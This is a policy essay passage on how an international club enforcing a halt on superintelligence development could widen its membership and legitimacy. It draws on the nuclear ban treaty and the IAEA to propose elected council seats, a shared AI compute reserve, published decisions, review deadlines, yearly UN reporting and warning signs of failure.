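Frustrated by slow disarmament, states without nuclear weapons negotiated their own treaty at the UN in 2017. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans making, having, using or threatening to use such weapons. They adopted it by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voting against. The talks took less than four months, largely because every nuclear-armed state stayed away.

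The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and that the treaty did not create customary law. In March 2021 Britain announced that it would raise its warhead ceiling to 260. SIPRI estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025.

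The treaty has therefore had no visible effect on the size of nuclear arsenals, though they might have grown faster without it. It has affected some investors. The large Dutch pension fund ABP, for example, decided in 2018 to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. The treaty's influence on American allies has been brief so far. Four NATO members observed the first meeting of the parties in 2022, but none attended the third in 2025.

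As with the nuclear ban, countries with no frontier developer could quickly write a ban on superintelligence that Washington and Beijing could easily ignore. A rival agreement with looser rules would be a greater danger to a halt. The states behind the nuclear ban had no bombs to share, but states outside an AI club could pool chips and researchers. China, a frontier state, already hosts the World AI Cooperation Organization. If a club left China out, the organisation's other members could turn to it for models and hardware.

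### Repairs and what they cost

The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a good model for elected seats. Its board has 35 members. The outgoing board chooses 13, mostly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms. The elected members haven't stopped the board from acting. In February 2006 it voted 27 to three to report Iran to the Security Council, and in June 2025 it voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its duties.

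Under the earlier plan to add four regional seats to MIRI's Executive Council, 170 states would share those seats in two-year terms, so each would serve about once in 85 years, compared with about once in 15 at the atomic agency. Adding seats would shorten the wait but let more members see sensitive inspection reports. Countries could instead form fixed groups, each electing a representative it can replace, as most directors of the International Monetary Fund are chosen.

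**Guaranteed access to safe AI.** The June 2026 order showed that users abroad can lose a model overnight, so a promise of access is not enough by itself. With about $150 million from donors, the atomic agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. An AI reserve with 0.1% of the world's computing power would need about 17,000 H100s, costing roughly $530 million at 2025 prices. An international body could run approved models on them and let governments use the models remotely, without handing over the weights. The body should be able to cut off a country only for a breach that inspectors have confirmed.

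Even that wouldn't satisfy many developing countries. The Geneva co-chairs' summary calls for building capacity, "not access alone". But if that included more data centres, inspectors would have more to watch. The founders could help these countries train model testers and inspectors and run permitted models in their own languages, without helping them train frontier models.

An easier step would be for the club to publish its limits, votes and reasons, along with the number of inspections in each member state. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar in a yearly statement that lists its conclusions by groups of countries and keeps the details confidential. Explaining why the club restricted a research method might teach readers the method, so some details might have to be deleted. An independent reviewer could approve these deletions, so that the founders couldn't use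 secrecy to hide favours to each other.

A review date for membership does little if the founders can ignore it. The UN Charter put a Charter review conference on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955. The Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time but never has. So the treaty should specify what happens if the review fails. For example, if the founders have not agreed on new council members by the end of the fourth year, the waiting states could elect members to fill the empty seats. Washington and Beijing would dislike this, but it would take effect only if the founders missed the deadline.

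The club should also report every year to a universal body. The UN General Assembly is a safer choice than the Geneva dialogue, which may not continue past 2027. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends the Assembly a yearly report, and the Antarctic Treaty's voting members made concessions while the Assembly was debating them. The scientific panel could check the technical parts of the club's report, if the Assembly renews the panel when its members' terms end in February 2029. Giving the Assembly power to overrule the club is unrealistic because the United States objects to the UN's role, but a yearly report would require the founders to give up only some privacy.

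Reports alone can become a formality. Participants at a Geneva event described by the Global Network Initiative complained that AI talks still offered symbolic inclusion rather than real agency, and had not shown how people's comments shaped the results. The club could be required to answer each recommendation from the Assembly in writing within 90 days. Governments already have to say which recommendations they accept in the UN's regular human rights reviews. Many then do little about the ones they accept, so this requirement works best alongside elected seats.

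### Signs that a club is failing to widen

The number of members is the easiest sign to follow. A halt that starts with 20 states and needs about 190 within four years has to add more than 40 a year, slightly faster than the High Seas Treaty's recent pace. But a club can add dozens of countries with no large data centres and still leave the dangerous capacity outside. An observer should also watch for these signs:

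- The share of the world's AI chips in non-member states stays level or rises while membership grows.
- The best outsider's lag behind the level the members gave up gets shorter from one year to the next.
- Applicants that meet the published conditions wait longer than the deadline, or members tie their entry to unrelated disputes.
- Governments that used to send observers stop coming.
- The founders postpone the membership review or fall behind on payments they promised to poorer members.
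- Outsiders begin to sell each other chips or computing power under an agreement of their own.

The last of these needs the fastest response, because outsiders that have a supply of their own lose much of their reason to join.
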